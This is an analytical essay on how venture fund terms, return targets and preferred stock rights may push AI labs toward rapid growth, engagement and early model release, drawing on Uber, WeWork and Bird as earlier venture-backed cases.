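# How venture fund economics shape AI labs' incentives toward engagement and rapid deployment

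## How venture funds make money and what their shares entitle them to

Venture capital is money that professional investors put into young, risky companies in return for shares. Most of those companies fail or disappoint, so the investors count on a few very large successes to pay for the rest. American venture firms backed Intel, Apple and Genentech early on. In the 2020s, venture firms have helped finance frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes a rival called Claude, had each raised more than $100bn from private investors by mid-2026.

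Money raised on these terms may push a lab to win users quickly, keep them on the product, and release new models sooner than it otherwise would. But labs also compete with one another and need extremely expensive computing, so a lab with no venture investors might behave in much the same way. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what a venture fund needs from a company and what its shares entitle it to demand.

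### Who supplies the money and who keeps the profit

Most venture funds are limited partnerships. Pension funds, university endowments, insurers and wealthy families supply most of the money as limited partners. The venture firm, such as Sequoia or Andreessen Horowitz, is the general partner, which picks the investments and often takes seats on the companies' boards. The law review article *Adventure Capital* describes how the banker Arthur Rock used this structure successfully in California in the 1960s, with a little over $3m from thirty wealthy individuals. Pension money followed after 1979, when the US Department of Labor relaxed its rules on what pension managers could prudently buy. Yearly commitments to venture funds rose from $100m–$200m in the 1970s to more than $4bn in the 1980s.

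The general partner usually charges an annual fee of about 2% of the fund's size, regardless of how the investments perform, and keeps about 20% of any profit, a share known as carry. The fund has a fixed life. In *LP Co-Investments in US VC*, PitchBook analysts Gao and Wilkins (2026) give ten years as the market standard and say that firms commonly add two one-year extensions.

Take a $500m fund on those terms. Ten years of fees at 2% come to $100m, which leaves $400m to invest. Suppose the general partner has told its limited partners to expect three times their money, or $1.5bn. They get back their $500m first and then 80% of the profit, so the fund's total proceeds P must satisfy:

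500 + 0.8 × (P − 500) = 1,500

That gives P = $1.75bn, so the $400m actually invested has to grow more than fourfold. Limited partners take $1bn of the $1.25bn profit, and the general partner takes $250m in carry on top of the $100m in fees.

Suppose, as often happens in successful funds, that one company supplies 60% of the proceeds, or $1.05bn. If the fund still owns 15% of that company at exit, meaning the sale or stock market listing that lets investors turn shares into cash, the company must be worth $7bn. If later fundraising rounds have cut the fund's stake to 5%, it must be worth $21bn. A company that reaches a valuation of $500m and pays its owners a steady dividend may be a fine business, but it adds very little to this fund's returns.

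The fund in the example is aiming for three times the money, an ambitious target that would put it in roughly the top tenth of funds that started in 2019. Carta, a company that keeps share and fund records, measures a fund's total value as the cash it has paid out plus the estimated worth of what it still holds. In Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* (2026), the total value of funds that started in 2019 was 3.01 times the money paid in at the 90th percentile, 1.9 times at the 75th and 1.33 times at the median.

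A fund's yearly return also depends on how long it holds an investment. Tripling money in four years is a return of about 32% a year, but tripling it in seven years is only about 17%. Over the full ten years it is under 12%, which a limited partner might hope to approach with much less risk in publicly traded shares. But maximizing the yearly return can conflict with maximizing the multiple. If a company triples in value in four years and then grows 10% a year for three more, an investor who waits gets four times the money instead of three, but the yearly return drops from 32% to 22%. Whether a general partner wants to sell early depends partly on which measure its limited partners care about.

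### The power law of returns

The 60% assumption comes from the power law of returns, the pattern in which a few investments produce most of a fund's proceeds. The first modern venture firm, American Research & Development, founded in 1946, showed this pattern. According to *Adventure Capital*, a single holding in the computer maker Digital Equipment produced most of the firm's gains over a quarter of a century. Kyle Stanford, PitchBook's research director for US venture, writes in *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025) that about 80% of venture investments return between nothing and the original stake, and fewer than 5% return at least 20 times the stake.

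If the $500m fund splits its $400m evenly among ten companies, the one that brings in $1.05bn has returned 26 times its $40m cost. If each company independently has a 5% chance of returning 20 times its cost, a fund with ten companies has only a 40% chance of holding even one that does. Because an investor can lose no more than the stake but the possible gain has no limit, a general partner has reason to turn down a company that will probably double in value and back one that will probably fail but could become enormous. The venture capitalist Peter Thiel has concluded that every company in a good portfolio must have that potential, and Bill Gurley of Benchmark has called venture capital "a grand slam business".

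The same lopsidedness appears across the whole market. In the first quarter of 2026, the sales of Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the security firm Wiz made up 81.2% of the value of all US venture exits, according to the *Q1 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), by PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the industry's trade body. SpaceX's listing the next quarter, at $1.7tn, was larger than all the exits of the previous five years combined, according to PitchBook's yearly totals.

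The investor Hany Nada (2026), in *The Myth of the VC Power Law*, accepts that the biggest exits dominate the industry's totals, but argues that an individual fund only needs exits that are large relative to its size. The arithmetic above supports this, since a $50m fund with the same terms and 15% stake needs an exit of $700m rather than $7bn.

Nada's argument is less reassuring for the funds that finance frontier labs, because those funds are so big. In the first half of 2026, Andreessen Horowitz raised $14.2bn, Founders Fund $10.6bn and Thrive Capital $10bn, according to the *Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026). Together that was 48.1% of all the money US venture funds raised. A $10bn fund with the same target needs $21bn from its best company. If it owns 2% of that company, the exit has to be worth just over $1tn. Anthropic came close to that in the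 second quarter of 2026, when it raised money at a valuation of $965bn, and a PitchBook analyst told Fortune (2026) that AI had "raised the bar" for what counts as an outsized valuation.

### Why paper gains are not enough

A venture firm stays in business by raising one fund after another, and it usually has to seek money for the next fund before the current one has finished. Limited partners therefore judge it on an incomplete record. They have some reason to rely on that record, since research by Harris, Jenkinson, Kaplan and Stucke, cited in *Adventure Capital*, found that a venture firm's performance in one fund helps predict its performance in the next.

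Until a fund's record is complete, much of it is an estimate. When a company raises a new round at a higher price, its earlier investors can mark up their holdings, which makes their fund look better even though no cash has moved between the fund and its limited partners. Stanford describes how the estimated value of venture holdings nearly doubled in 2021 and how this helped firms raise record sums, including $222.4bn in 2022. By 2025 the yearly total had fallen to $74.9bn.

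What went wrong in between was a lack of cash coming back:

- Since 2022, limited partners have paid roughly $200bn more into US venture funds than they have received, by Gao and Wilkins' figures. The median North American fund from every starting year since 2015 has yet to pay back what its limited partners put in. For funds that began in 2018 or later, the same is true even at the top tenth.
- Fewer than half of the funds that began in 2019 and 2020 have returned any cash at all, according to Carta's *VC Fund Performance* (2026). Of those from 2017 and 2018, fewer than 20% have paid back the full amount.
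- On the investment platform AngelList, whose funds invest mainly at the earliest stages, the median 2017 fund had returned 34 cents on the dollar by July 2026 and the median 2019 fund 15 cents, as AngelList's *Fund Benchmarks* (2026) shows.

Limited partners have responded by putting more of their money into firms they know. Through September 2026, firms on their fourth fund or later took 88.2% of the money that US venture funds raised, and first-time funds took about 4.5%, according to PitchBook and NVCA's *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026). Big funds can then outbid smaller ones for the best companies. Stanford said in Fortune's *The SpaceX IPO marks a lopsided win for venture* (2026) that big funds will also dominate the market for limited partners' money if they "continue to drive returns". The higher prices they pay for companies also mean that each investment needs a larger exit.

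Even a successful listing pays out slowly, because existing investors normally agree not to sell for some months afterwards, a period known as a lockup. Stanford and colleagues warn that share prices may move sharply before general partners can sell.

### How much of the money goes to AI

According to PitchBook and NVCA, US venture investment reached $515.8bn in the first nine months of 2026, about 44% above the previous full-year record, and AI companies received 82.7% of it. OpenAI and Anthropic alone received over 60% of all US venture dollars in the first half of the year, according to PitchBook data cited in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026).

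Adding up the rounds gives a somewhat lower figure. SiliconANGLE (2026) lists $122bn for OpenAI and $30bn for Anthropic in the first quarter, and Anthropic raised another $65bn in the second. Together, that is $217bn out of $412.7bn, or about 53%. Stanford and colleagues note that investors had promised $15bn of the $65bn earlier, so not all of it was new. It seems safe to say that the two companies raised more than half of the total, but the 60% figure may depend on what one counts.

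Venture funds supply only part of this money. US venture funds raised $108.5bn from their limited partners in the same nine months in which companies took in $515.8bn. The comparison is rough because funds also spend money raised in earlier years, but that probably doesn't explain such a wide gap. Stanford attributes much of the capital in the largest AI deals of 2025 to big technology companies, which do not have ten-year funds to wind up or limited partners to repay. In the first half of 2026, corporate investors took part in 21.1% of US venture deals, but those deals accounted for 82.6% of the dollars.

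Venture fund economics apply to only some of a frontier lab's shareholders, but the labs matter a great deal to the venture firms among them. According to Axios, venture firms pitch limited partners on "access", meaning a stake in the few companies whose listings could return real cash after years of small payouts. A firm that has made this pitch needs the listings to happen and to go well.

### What preferred stock adds to an ordinary share

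Founders and employees usually hold common stock, or options to buy it. Venture investors usually buy preferred stock, which carries extra rights. The details of these rights vary from deal to deal, but one example is enough to explain most of them. Suppose an investor pays $100m for 20% of a company, which values the whole company at $500m. If the company has 100 million shares, the investor holds 20 million of them, bought at $5 each.

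A liquidation preference entitles an investor to be repaid a set amount before common shareholders get anything when the company is sold or closes down. With a one-times preference, an investor who paid $100m is owed $100m. Some investors negotiate a higher multiple. When investors from several rounds hold preferences, the contracts also set the order in which they are repaid.

Conversion is the right to swap preferred shares for common ones, normally one for one at the start. An investor who converts gives up the preference and takes 20% of the proceeds instead. Holders of ordinary, non-participating preferred stock have to choose between the two, and will pick whichever pays more. Holders of participating preferred stock get both, first taking the $100m and then sharing in what is left as though they had converted.

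Anti-dilution protection changes the rate at which an investor's shares convert to common stock if the company later sells shares for less than the investor paid. Suppose the company sells 20 million new shares at $2.50. Without protection, the investor's stake falls from 20% to 16.7%. Under the harshest version, a full ratchet, the investor converts as if it too had paid $2.50, receives 40 million shares and ends up with 28.6%. The founders' and employees' stake falls from 80% to 57.1%, instead of 66.7% without the ratchet. A milder and more common version uses a weighted average of the old and new prices, which here sets the conversion price at about $4.58 and leaves the investor with 17.9%. Either way, holders of common stock, who usually include the people running the company, bear most of the cost of a falling valuation.

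A redemption right lets an investor require the company, or sometimes its founders, to buy back the investor's shares after a set date or event. A young company that spends everything it raises can rarely afford to do so, so the right mostly serves to set a deadline and give the investor bargaining power. Investors in two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu, held redeemable shares.

Protective provisions let preferred shareholders veto certain decisions, typically including a sale of the company, an issue of new shares that would rank ahead of theirs, and a change to the company's charter. Investors often hold board seats as well. *Adventure Capital* points out that venture contracts separate the right to cash from the right to vote, so an investor's influence can be larger or smaller than its percentage of the shares.

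Preferred stock usually converts automatically into common stock when the company lists on a stock exchange, provided the listing meets agreed conditions such as a minimum share price or a minimum amount raised. The investor then loses its preferences and most of its vetoes, but holds shares that it can sell.

### The payoff, and who would take a gamble

The table shows what the investor in the example receives at different sale prices, in millions of dollars, if it holds the only preferred shares and the company has no debt.

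| Sale price | Investor, non-participating | Common shareholders | Investor, if participating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 300 | 100 | 200 | 140 |
| 500 | 100 | 400 | 180 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 280 |

The ordinary, non-participating investor receives $100m at any sale price between $100m and $500m. Above $500m, 20% of the company is worth more than the preference, so the investor's payoff rises by 20 cents for each extra dollar of the sale price.

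If a buyer offers $300m for the company, the investor would receive $100m and the common shareholders $200m. The company could instead reject the offer and try a risky expansion, with a 20% chance of making it worth $1bn and an 80% chance of leaving it worth $100m. The gamble is worth $280m on average, less than the offer, but the investor should still prefer it. The investor has a 20% chance of receiving $200m and otherwise gets its $100m back, for an average of $120m. The common shareholders would give up a certain $200m for an average of $160m. Within the flat range, the investor loses nothing when the company's value falls, so it can gain from a gamble while the founders and staff bear the losses.

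This depends heavily on the numbers. If the failed expansion would leave the company worth only $40m, the investor's average payout falls to $72m and it should take the offer. When the sale price is close to the preference, the incentives reverse. At an offer of $110m, the investor gets $100m and wants to sell, while the common shareholders get $10m between them and have almost nothing to lose by gambling. Participation also matters. A participating investor would get $140m from the $300m sale and an average of $136m from the first gamble, so it would take the sale. Preferred stock therefore makes investors reckless only under certain terms and within a certain range of prices.

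For labs whose valuations have climbed as fast as Anthropic's, most investors are well outside that range. Before its $65bn round the company was valued at $900bn, up from $350bn three months earlier. If all its preferred shares carried a plain one-times preference and the company sold for $600bn, investors who had bought at the lower price would convert and make a large profit, while those who had bought in the latest round would only get their money back. Preferred shareholders can therefore disagree about risk, which is one of the tensions that *Adventure Capital* describes as multiplying when a startup takes on more investors.

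### Three routes from fund terms to company behaviour

This suggests three hypotheses about how venture money could change what an AI lab does, but it doesn't prove any of them. Actual cases can support or undermine each one.

**Return targets favour outsized growth.** A fund that needs a $7bn or a $1tn exit gains little from a company with a modest, reliable business. Its general partner would probably favour plans aimed at a mass market, and founders who want the money would probably write such plans. There are signs of this at the smaller end of the market. Rick Zullo of the venture firm Equal Ventures, interviewed in the publication by Stanford and colleagues, describes growing companies with healthy cash flow that come to look like "zombies" in venture portfolios because they are out of fashion. If the hypothesis is right, an AI lab would prefer reaching hundreds of millions of users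 to selling a narrower product that covers its costs sooner.

A fund's limited life, its yearly rate of return and the need to show results before raising the next fund all reward a quick rise in the value of its companies. Venture firms also learned early on to invest in stages. Each payment is meant to carry the company to an agreed milestone, and the firm can stop investing if the company misses it. Some contracts divide a single investment into tranches, parts that the investor pays only when a stated condition is met. If that condition is a product launch or a number of users, the contract rewards early release.

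There are good reasons to doubt the strong form of this second hypothesis. Funds do outlast their ten years, as the figures on unreturned cash show. An investor can also sell its shares to another investor without waiting for an exit, and AI companies' share of such trading rose from 2% in 2022 to 44% in 2025, according to data from the trading platform Forge Global that Gao and Wilkins cite. Many of the largest venture firms have also registered as investment advisers, which lets them hold shares for long periods after a listing. The time between funding rounds may matter more. Gao and Wilkins put the median at 1.3 years for AI startups, against 1.9 years for other startups. A lab that must go back to investors every 16 months or so needs something new to show them each time, whatever the life of their funds.

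**Share terms favour risk or a listing.** An investor in the flat part of the payoff, where a slightly higher sale price brings them nothing more, may prefer a gamble to a safe sale. Redemption rights can let investors demand cash if the company fails to list. Price protection makes a lower-priced round painful for founders, which gives them a reason to keep growth figures rising. Founders also have a reason to want a listing, because automatic conversion removes the preferences that rank ahead of them. Of the three hypotheses, this one depends most on the wording of contracts, and much of it may have no practical effect on a lab worth many times what its investors paid.

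Any assessment of these rights should distinguish between what investors can order a company to do and what the company does because it needs their money. A veto can block a sale but can't force the company to release a model. A board majority can replace the chief executive, but investors in the most sought-after labs may hold few seats or none. They also lack a strong bargaining position. Gao and Wilkins estimate that in the first quarter of 2026, investors had $1 available for every 90 cents that the most mature AI startups were seeking, so those companies could be selective about their investors.

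Yet a lab that can refuse any single investor still has to satisfy some investor. Stanford and colleagues write that companies which raised money quickly at high prices must show fast growth to raise again, or risk a round at a lower price. This pressure would exist even if no investor gave orders and all of them held plain common stock. A rival lab's new model can create much the same pressure without any investor being involved.

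### Why usage stands in for value

A company without profits has to persuade investors that profits will come, and for a consumer product the best early evidence is often engagement. Common measures of engagement are the number of people who use the product in a day, week or month, the time they spend on it, and retention, which is the share of new users who still use it after a given period. Dividing daily users by monthly users roughly shows how habitual that use is. A ratio near one means that people come back almost every day.

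Retention has the closest link to revenue. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and 10% of subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber then stays for ten months and pays $200. If the company cuts cancellations to 5%, the average subscriber stays for 20 months and pays $400, with no change in the price or the number of sign-ups. An investor who sees retention improve can raise their estimate of what every present and future customer is worth, which helps explain why a small change in usage can change what investors will pay.

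The value of engagement depends on how a company makes money. A company that sells advertising can show more ads the longer people use its product. With a flat subscription, heavier use may keep a customer from cancelling, but it also raises the company's costs, because every answer takes computing power. A company that bills businesses by the amount of text its model processes earns more as they use it more, even if no person spends more time looking at a screen. The incentive to hold people's attention should therefore be strongest in companies that sell advertising or expect to, and weakest in those whose models are used mainly by other software.

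Once a company has revenue, investors also give engagement less weight and tend to look at run-rate revenue, which scales up a recent month or quarter to a full year. Stanford and colleagues attribute the highest AI valuations of 2026 to expectations of "fast revenue growth and market capture", and usage figures are mainly evidence of market capture. Usage is also easier to buy than revenue growth. A company with plenty of investors' money can charge less than its service costs to provide, as Uber did for years, and its usage will climb whether or not people would pay the full price.

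## Uber and the evidence from earlier venture-backed companies

Uber began as a way to book a black car and driver in San Francisco for about one and a half times the price of a taxi. Then two smaller startups, Sidecar and Lyft, let people carry passengers in their own cars. Uber asked the city's regulators to shut these rivals down, and when the city didn't act, Uber adopted the same model. *Venture Predation* (Wansley and Weinstein, 2023) recounts this history and argues that Uber went on to win its market through a price war that few investors outside venture capital would have paid for.

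### How Uber spent its investors' money

By the time Uber went public in May 2019, it had raised about $24bn from private investors. It owned little property and had a modest payroll, so it could spend heavily on subsidies. It paid drivers bonuses for completing a set number of trips, cut fares and gave away rides. In 2014 it advertised a 25% fare cut that made uberX half the price of a taxi.

Uber's operating losses totaled about $12bn over five years: $644m in 2014, $1.3bn in 2015, $3bn in 2016, $4.1bn in 2017 and $3bn in 2018. Cheap rides account for only part of that, since Uber also spent more than $2.5bn on self-driving cars before giving up on them. But its listing documents acknowledged that payments to drivers and riders could produce "a negative margin" until the business was large enough to reduce them.

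The spending bought Uber a large market share. By early 2015, it had more than 90% of the US ride-hailing market. In New York, ride-hailing apps' share of all taxi and app rides rose from 12% in January 2015 to 76% in February 2020. Uber lost some market share to Lyft after a series of scandals in 2017 and 2018, and by May 2023 it had about three quarters of the US market and Lyft had the rest. The price of a ride on the two services rose by 92% between January 2018 and July 2021, partly because of a shortage of drivers.

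Uber investors' returns depended mostly on when they bought. The venture firm Benchmark put $9m into an early round in 2011, sold $900m of its shares in 2018, and had made about $5.8bn in total after the listing. Menlo Ventures invested $20m in the next round and later sold half its shares at 93 times what it had paid. Travis Kalanick, the co-founder who ran Uber until 2017, sold $1.4bn of shares before the listing and still held $5.3bn worth at the listing price. Investors who bought when Uber was valued at $76bn did much worse, since the company was worth $69.7bn at the end of its first day of public trading.

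### The venture predation argument

In traditional predatory pricing, a company charges less than its costs until its rivals leave the market, then raises prices above the competitive level to recover its losses. From the 1950s, economists associated with the University of Chicago argued that this strategy rarely makes sense. They reasoned that the predator loses the most money because it has the most customers, and that when it raises prices, rivals that shut down can return and new competitors can enter. The US Supreme Court largely accepted this view. Since 1993, anyone suing over predatory pricing has had to show that the accused company had a realistic prospect of recovering its losses, which plaintiffs have found almost impossible.

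Wansley and Weinstein argue that venture capital gets around these difficulties, in three steps:

1. Venture investors give a startup far more money than it needs to build its product.
2. The startup charges less than its costs, which brings in customers quickly and drives out rivals that can't afford the same losses.
3. Once the startup dominates its market, the early investors, and often the founders, sell their shares to people who expect it to raise prices and earn monopoly profits.

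The early investors can make money even if those profits never come, as long as they can sell their shares to a buyer who thinks the profits are likely enough to justify a high price. A fund takes time to choose its companies and more time to sell them, so Wansley and Weinstein estimate that a startup has only about five or six years to grow in between. Cutting prices is a quicker and more certain way to gain users in that time than inventing a better product.

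Buyers often accept user growth in place of profit. Facebook paid $1bn for Instagram, which then had no revenue, because it saw the app's rapid growth as a threat. More than three quarters of the companies that listed in the US in 2017 had lost money in the previous twelve months.

Secrecy may also help. A private company in the US doesn't have to publish its accounts, so a competitor and its lenders can't easily tell whether the company's low prices come from lower costs or from subsidies. The lenders may then refuse to fund a price war that the competitor seems likely to lose. A listed company that lost billions on purpose would have to justify the losses to shareholders every quarter.

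One obvious objection is that the later buyers would have to be fools. Wansley and Weinstein reply that even a small chance of a monopoly can justify a high price. Suppose an investor thought Uber would be worth $500bn if it ended up with little competition and $10bn if it didn't. Ignoring the years of waiting, paying a price that valued Uber at $76bn would be a fair bet if the chance of success, p, satisfied:

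p × 500 + (1 − p) × 10 = 76

That gives p = 13.5%, so a buyer can be rational and still lose money more than six times out of seven. An early investor who sells at that price gets cash for that small chance of success, and the company's eventual outcome no longer affects their return.

### WeWork and Bird

WeWork took long leases on office space and rented out desks for short periods. By 2019 it had raised over $12bn, and investors valued it at $47bn. Competitors said it opened offices within a few blocks of theirs and offered their tenants months of free rent. The owner of one small rival cut the price of a desk from $550 to $350 a month to keep up. The founder of another tried to raise venture money to compete, but says investors asked why they should back his company instead of WeWork.

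When WeWork filed to list in 2019, its accounts showed a loss of $1.69bn for the previous year. Investors lost interest and the company withdrew the listing. The Japanese investor SoftBank had invested or lent more than $20bn and lost most of it. Benchmark, an early investor, had already sold shares for $315.5m, about 15 times its investment. WeWork's co-founder Adam Neumann had taken out at least $700m through share sales and loans.

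Bird, which rented out electric scooters, expanded to 120 cities within fourteen months of its founding. It filled pavements with scooters so that one was always nearby, and accepted that many would be stolen or broken. By its own figures, it later had a net loss of $9.66 for every $10 of revenue. Lime, a rival that also had venture money, at first charged even less, and Bird never dominated the market. Bird's founder nevertheless sold $44m of shares in June 2018, when investors were still competing to buy in.

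Wansley and Weinstein argue that venture predation is most vulnerable to a rival whose investors are equally generous. If they are right, AI labs are less likely to drive each other out by pricing below cost, since several of them can raise enormous sums, but they could still spend years undercutting one another.

### Efficiency, introductory prices and Uber's later profits

Uber may have offered something better than a taxi. Its app made it easier to order a car and removed the need for a human dispatcher, and the company avoided rules that had limited the number of taxis in some cities. Wansley and Weinstein respond that Lyft and some taxi companies soon had similar apps, and that any competitor could use the new rules. They add that making drivers buy and insure their own cars probably raised costs, because a taxi company can get bulk discounts.

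This shows that Uber had no lasting advantage over its competitors, but riders may still have gained more than a subsidy. A better way of ordering a taxi still benefits riders after competitors copy it. Regulators in most cities also fixed taxi fares, so taxi companies couldn't have matched a more efficient competitor's prices. Wansley and Weinstein accept that breaking up the old licensing system may have benefited the public. The price war with Lyft is stronger evidence that subsidies mattered, because Lyft had much the same technology and worked under the same rules. But Lyft survived, which makes the price war harder to distinguish from ordinary, though very expensive, competition.

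Low prices can also be a normal way to start a business. A ride-hailing app needs plenty of drivers to keep waits short and plenty of riders to keep drivers busy, so a new one may have to pay both groups to join. Wansley and Weinstein agree that such pricing is often legitimate. They call it predatory when a company aims it at particular rivals and keeps it up for years. Uber created fake Lyft accounts to find out what Lyft was paying, tracked drivers who worked for both services, and offered those drivers bonuses. Its prices began to rise noticeably only in 2018, at least three years after it won more than 90% of the ride-hailing market.

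How long Uber's subsidies lasted seems more telling than whom they targeted. Any company competing closely with a rival will study its prices and try to hire its workers, though most won't create fake accounts to do it. Introductory discounts don't as easily explain losses that continue for years after a company has won most of the market.

Uber's later profits are a more serious challenge. Uber had just reported its first quarterly operating profit when Wansley and Weinstein published their article in 2023, and they doubted that it could last. But Uber's annual accounts show operating profits of about $1.1bn for 2023 and $2.8bn for 2024. The business was therefore not hopeless, and the people who bought shares before it was profitable were not necessarily deceived.

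Those two years of profit amount to only about a third of the operating losses from 2014 to 2018. It is also unclear from them how much of the profit comes from weaker competition and how much from size or better management. Benchmark had sold $900m of shares five years before Uber's first full year of operating profit, so the early investors would have had the same incentive to pay for growth even if the profits had never arrived.

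Wansley and Weinstein concede that a private equity firm or an eccentric billionaire might fund the same strategy, but they think venture firms are unusually well suited to it because they are used to large losses and to most of their companies failing. That's plausible, but they don't compare how often venture-backed and other companies sell below cost. They also chose Uber, WeWork and Bird because of how those companies behaved. The three cases are good evidence that return targets can lead investors to fund enormous losses in pursuit of growth, but they don't show how common this is or whether the same companies would have acted differently with other investors.

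### How investors persuade founders to take risks

None of this explains why a founder would go along with it. A venture fund can do well even if most of its companies fail, but a founder usually has only one company. Broughman and Wansley (2023) address this problem in *Risk-Seeking Governance*, where they argue that investors usually want more risk than founders do. They think the traditional academic view gets this backwards by treating investors on boards as a check on founders, who might otherwise waste money or take foolish risks.

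Broughman and Wansley have good evidence about what investors want. Chris Dixon of Andreessen Horowitz published figures from a large limited partner showing that the most successful funds had more money-losing investments than other funds did. A 2013 study by Michael Ewens and colleagues, which Broughman and Wansley cite, sorted venture funds by how much of their risk was specific to the companies they held. The riskiest 25% of funds beat the return that standard models predicted by 2.55% per quarter, while the safest 25% fell short by 1.6%. Some of that gap may exist because a fund that happens to own a company as successful as Google will look both risky and successful.

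Broughman and Wansley use a worked example to show how preferred stock can change a founder's choice. A startup needs $20m from investors, in two payments of $10m. The founder can choose a cautious plan or a risky one, each with four equally likely outcomes. The investors hold participating preferred stock, so they first take back their $20m and then share what is left with the founder. The table shows the outcomes in millions of dollars.

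| How things go | Cautious plan: company value | Left after $20m | Risky plan: company value | Left after $20m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad start, bad finish | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad start, good finish | 25 | 5 | 50 | 30 |
| Good start, bad finish | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good start, good finish | 75 | 55 | 150 | 130 |

The risky plan is worth $50m on average, compared with $33m for the cautious plan, but it leaves the company worthless half the time. If everyone held common stock, a founder who dislikes risk would narrowly prefer the cautious plan, because it always pays something. With preferred stock, the founder gets nothing in the two bad-finish cases under either plan. The risky plan then becomes the better choice for the founder, because the cautious plan no longer guarantees a payout.

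The founder is now willing to gamble but has to bear a lot of risk. In the example, the founder's share of the risky plan is worth $30m on average. Broughman and Wansley assume that a founder's satisfaction rises with the square root of the money received, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Such a founder would find a guaranteed $12.7m just as attractive as the gamble. Now suppose the investors offer to buy $2m of the founder's shares at a fair price halfway through, if the company has started well. The founder's average payout is still $30m, but the equivalent guaranteed sum rises to $15.2m. The early sale makes the founder noticeably better off and costs the investors nothing on average.

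Broughman and Wansley think venture investors offer founders a bargain. Founders pursue a high-risk plan, and in return investors let them sell some shares early, let them keep their jobs if things go badly, and help them find a new position if the company fails. These promises are unwritten, so investors need a reputation for keeping them. One Silicon Valley lawyer estimated in 2021 that half of early funding rounds included some sale of founders' shares. Letting founders cash out so soon would be strange if investors only wanted to keep them working hard.

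The example's result depends on the numbers chosen. Broughman and Wansley acknowledge that ordinary, non-participating preferred stock can make founders more cautious when the likely sale prices are close to the point at which investors would convert to common stock. They also can't observe what investors say to founders in private, so much of their evidence about it is indirect, such as the advice that investors publish.

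Some of that advice concerns how soon to release a product. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the venture firm Greylock, tells startups in a race to grow that they should launch products that embarrass them and put off any problem that won't kill the company soon. His example is PayPal, which started processing payments before it knew how to prevent credit card fraud, and absorbed the losses. He accepts that some fields, such as synthetic biology, need tighter control of risk.

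At least one account describes an investor directly pushing a company to hire faster. Parker Conrad, who ran the insurance startup Zenefits, recalled telling a board member from Andreessen Horowitz that the company planned to hire 20 salespeople by the end of 2014. The board member said the target should be five times higher. Zenefits went on to let staff sell insurance without the licences they needed, until regulators investigated. Faster hiring probably made it harder to check who had a licence, though it would be too much to blame the hiring target for the unlicensed sales.

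Investors have been losing the power to give such orders. They controlled 37.3% of startup boards after the first main funding round in 2002, but only 10.1% in 2017. They also replace founders less often. In a study from the mid-1990s, 40% of founding chief executives lost the job within 40 months. Among companies first funded between 2004 and 2014, about 15% had replaced the founder within four years. If investors still get the risk-taking they want, they must increasingly get it by choosing ambitious founders, rewarding them, and deciding whether to fund the next round.

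The bargain leaves out nearly everyone else. Employees who hold shares or options face as much risk as founders but usually can't negotiate to sell their stakes early. Taxi drivers who borrowed to buy cars because Uber paid well could find the loans unaffordable once the subsidies ended. Customers of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose venture investors didn't take board seats, lost billions of dollars when its managers misused their deposits.

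Powerful investors can also restrain a founder. Michael Ewens and Matt Marx found in a 2018 study that startups did better when venture investors replaced their founders, and concluded that the change itself caused some of the improvement. But when Benchmark sued Kalanick in 2017, after his conduct had begun to damage Uber, other founders and investors criticised the firm. One investor said publicly that he wouldn't take Benchmark's money to open a McDonald's. A venture firm that depends on founders choosing it has reason to avoid such criticism.

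### Does a fund's age change how it invests?

The effect of a fund's limited life has better statistical support than the other two hypotheses, but most of that support is for a narrower claim than the one that matters for AI labs. *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms* (Barrot, 2014) studied investments by 3,435 funds between 1980 and 2010, comparing funds of different ages and following individual funds as they got older. Funds age at the same rate whatever happens in the market, so this isolates the effect of having less time left fairly cleanly.

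Older funds chose companies that were 3.5 years older than those chosen by funds in their first three years, and that had raised an average of half a funding round more. After accounting for other differences, funds that were one standard deviation older chose companies that were 8–16% more mature. Barrot found no such pattern among corporate investors and "evergreen" funds, which reinvest their proceeds and have no fixed end date. This makes it more likely that a fund's end date causes the effect.

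Funds with more time left also chose companies whose patent stocks later grew faster. Among experienced investors, a typical gap in fund age raised the chance of a successful exit by 2.4 percentage points. Older funds seem to look for companies they can sell before the fund ends, as their limited partners would also want.

This evidence is about which companies a fund buys. It doesn't show that an ageing fund makes the companies it already owns release products sooner. Barrot mentions two papers that come closer to the question. In Kandel, Leshchinskii and Yuklea's 2011 theoretical model, a fund's age affects whether it continues or stops a project. Masulis and Nahata found in 2009 that funds sell companies for less near the end of their own lives. A deadline can therefore cost investors money at the exit, but a fund that sells a company early hasn't necessarily rushed its product.

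The 2017 version of *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms* also finds that managers choose less innovative companies after their fund's early results have been good. Research on buyout funds, which purchase whole companies, found that younger funds that have done badly tend to make riskier purchases towards the end of their lives. Both patterns are consistent with pay through carry, which gives managers a profit to protect when the fund is ahead and little to lose when it is behind.

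There are two reasons to expect a weaker effect on AI labs. Barrot found that fund age mattered less in hot markets, when share prices had risen unusually fast or companies were reaching an exit sooner, and AI in 2026 is such a market. The largest labs also get much of their money from corporations, and Barrot found no effect for corporate investors.

A fund's deadline may affect which industries get money more than it affects how any one company behaves. In a 2011 survey by the National Venture Capital Association, close to 40% of venture firms said they had moved money away from companies working on treatments for serious diseases such as cancer and diabetes because US drug approval took so long. The economist Josh Lerner has observed that venture funds concentrate on fields like software and social networking, where new products appear quickly. Venture-backed companies may therefore release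 products quickly partly because investors avoided companies that would take longer.

### When venture money buys time

Venture funding can also give a company more time than a bank loan would. A business that borrows from a bank has to pay interest from the start, so it needs revenue soon, and the bank would probably forbid it to expand while losing money on each sale. Shareholders can wait for a return. Broughman and Wansley regard this patience as a danger because it lets companies grow before they know how to make a profit. Sam Altman, then president of the startup incubator Y Combinator and later chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar complaint in 2015, writing that startups justified their losses by claiming that they would keep every customer forever or that robots would soon replace their staff.

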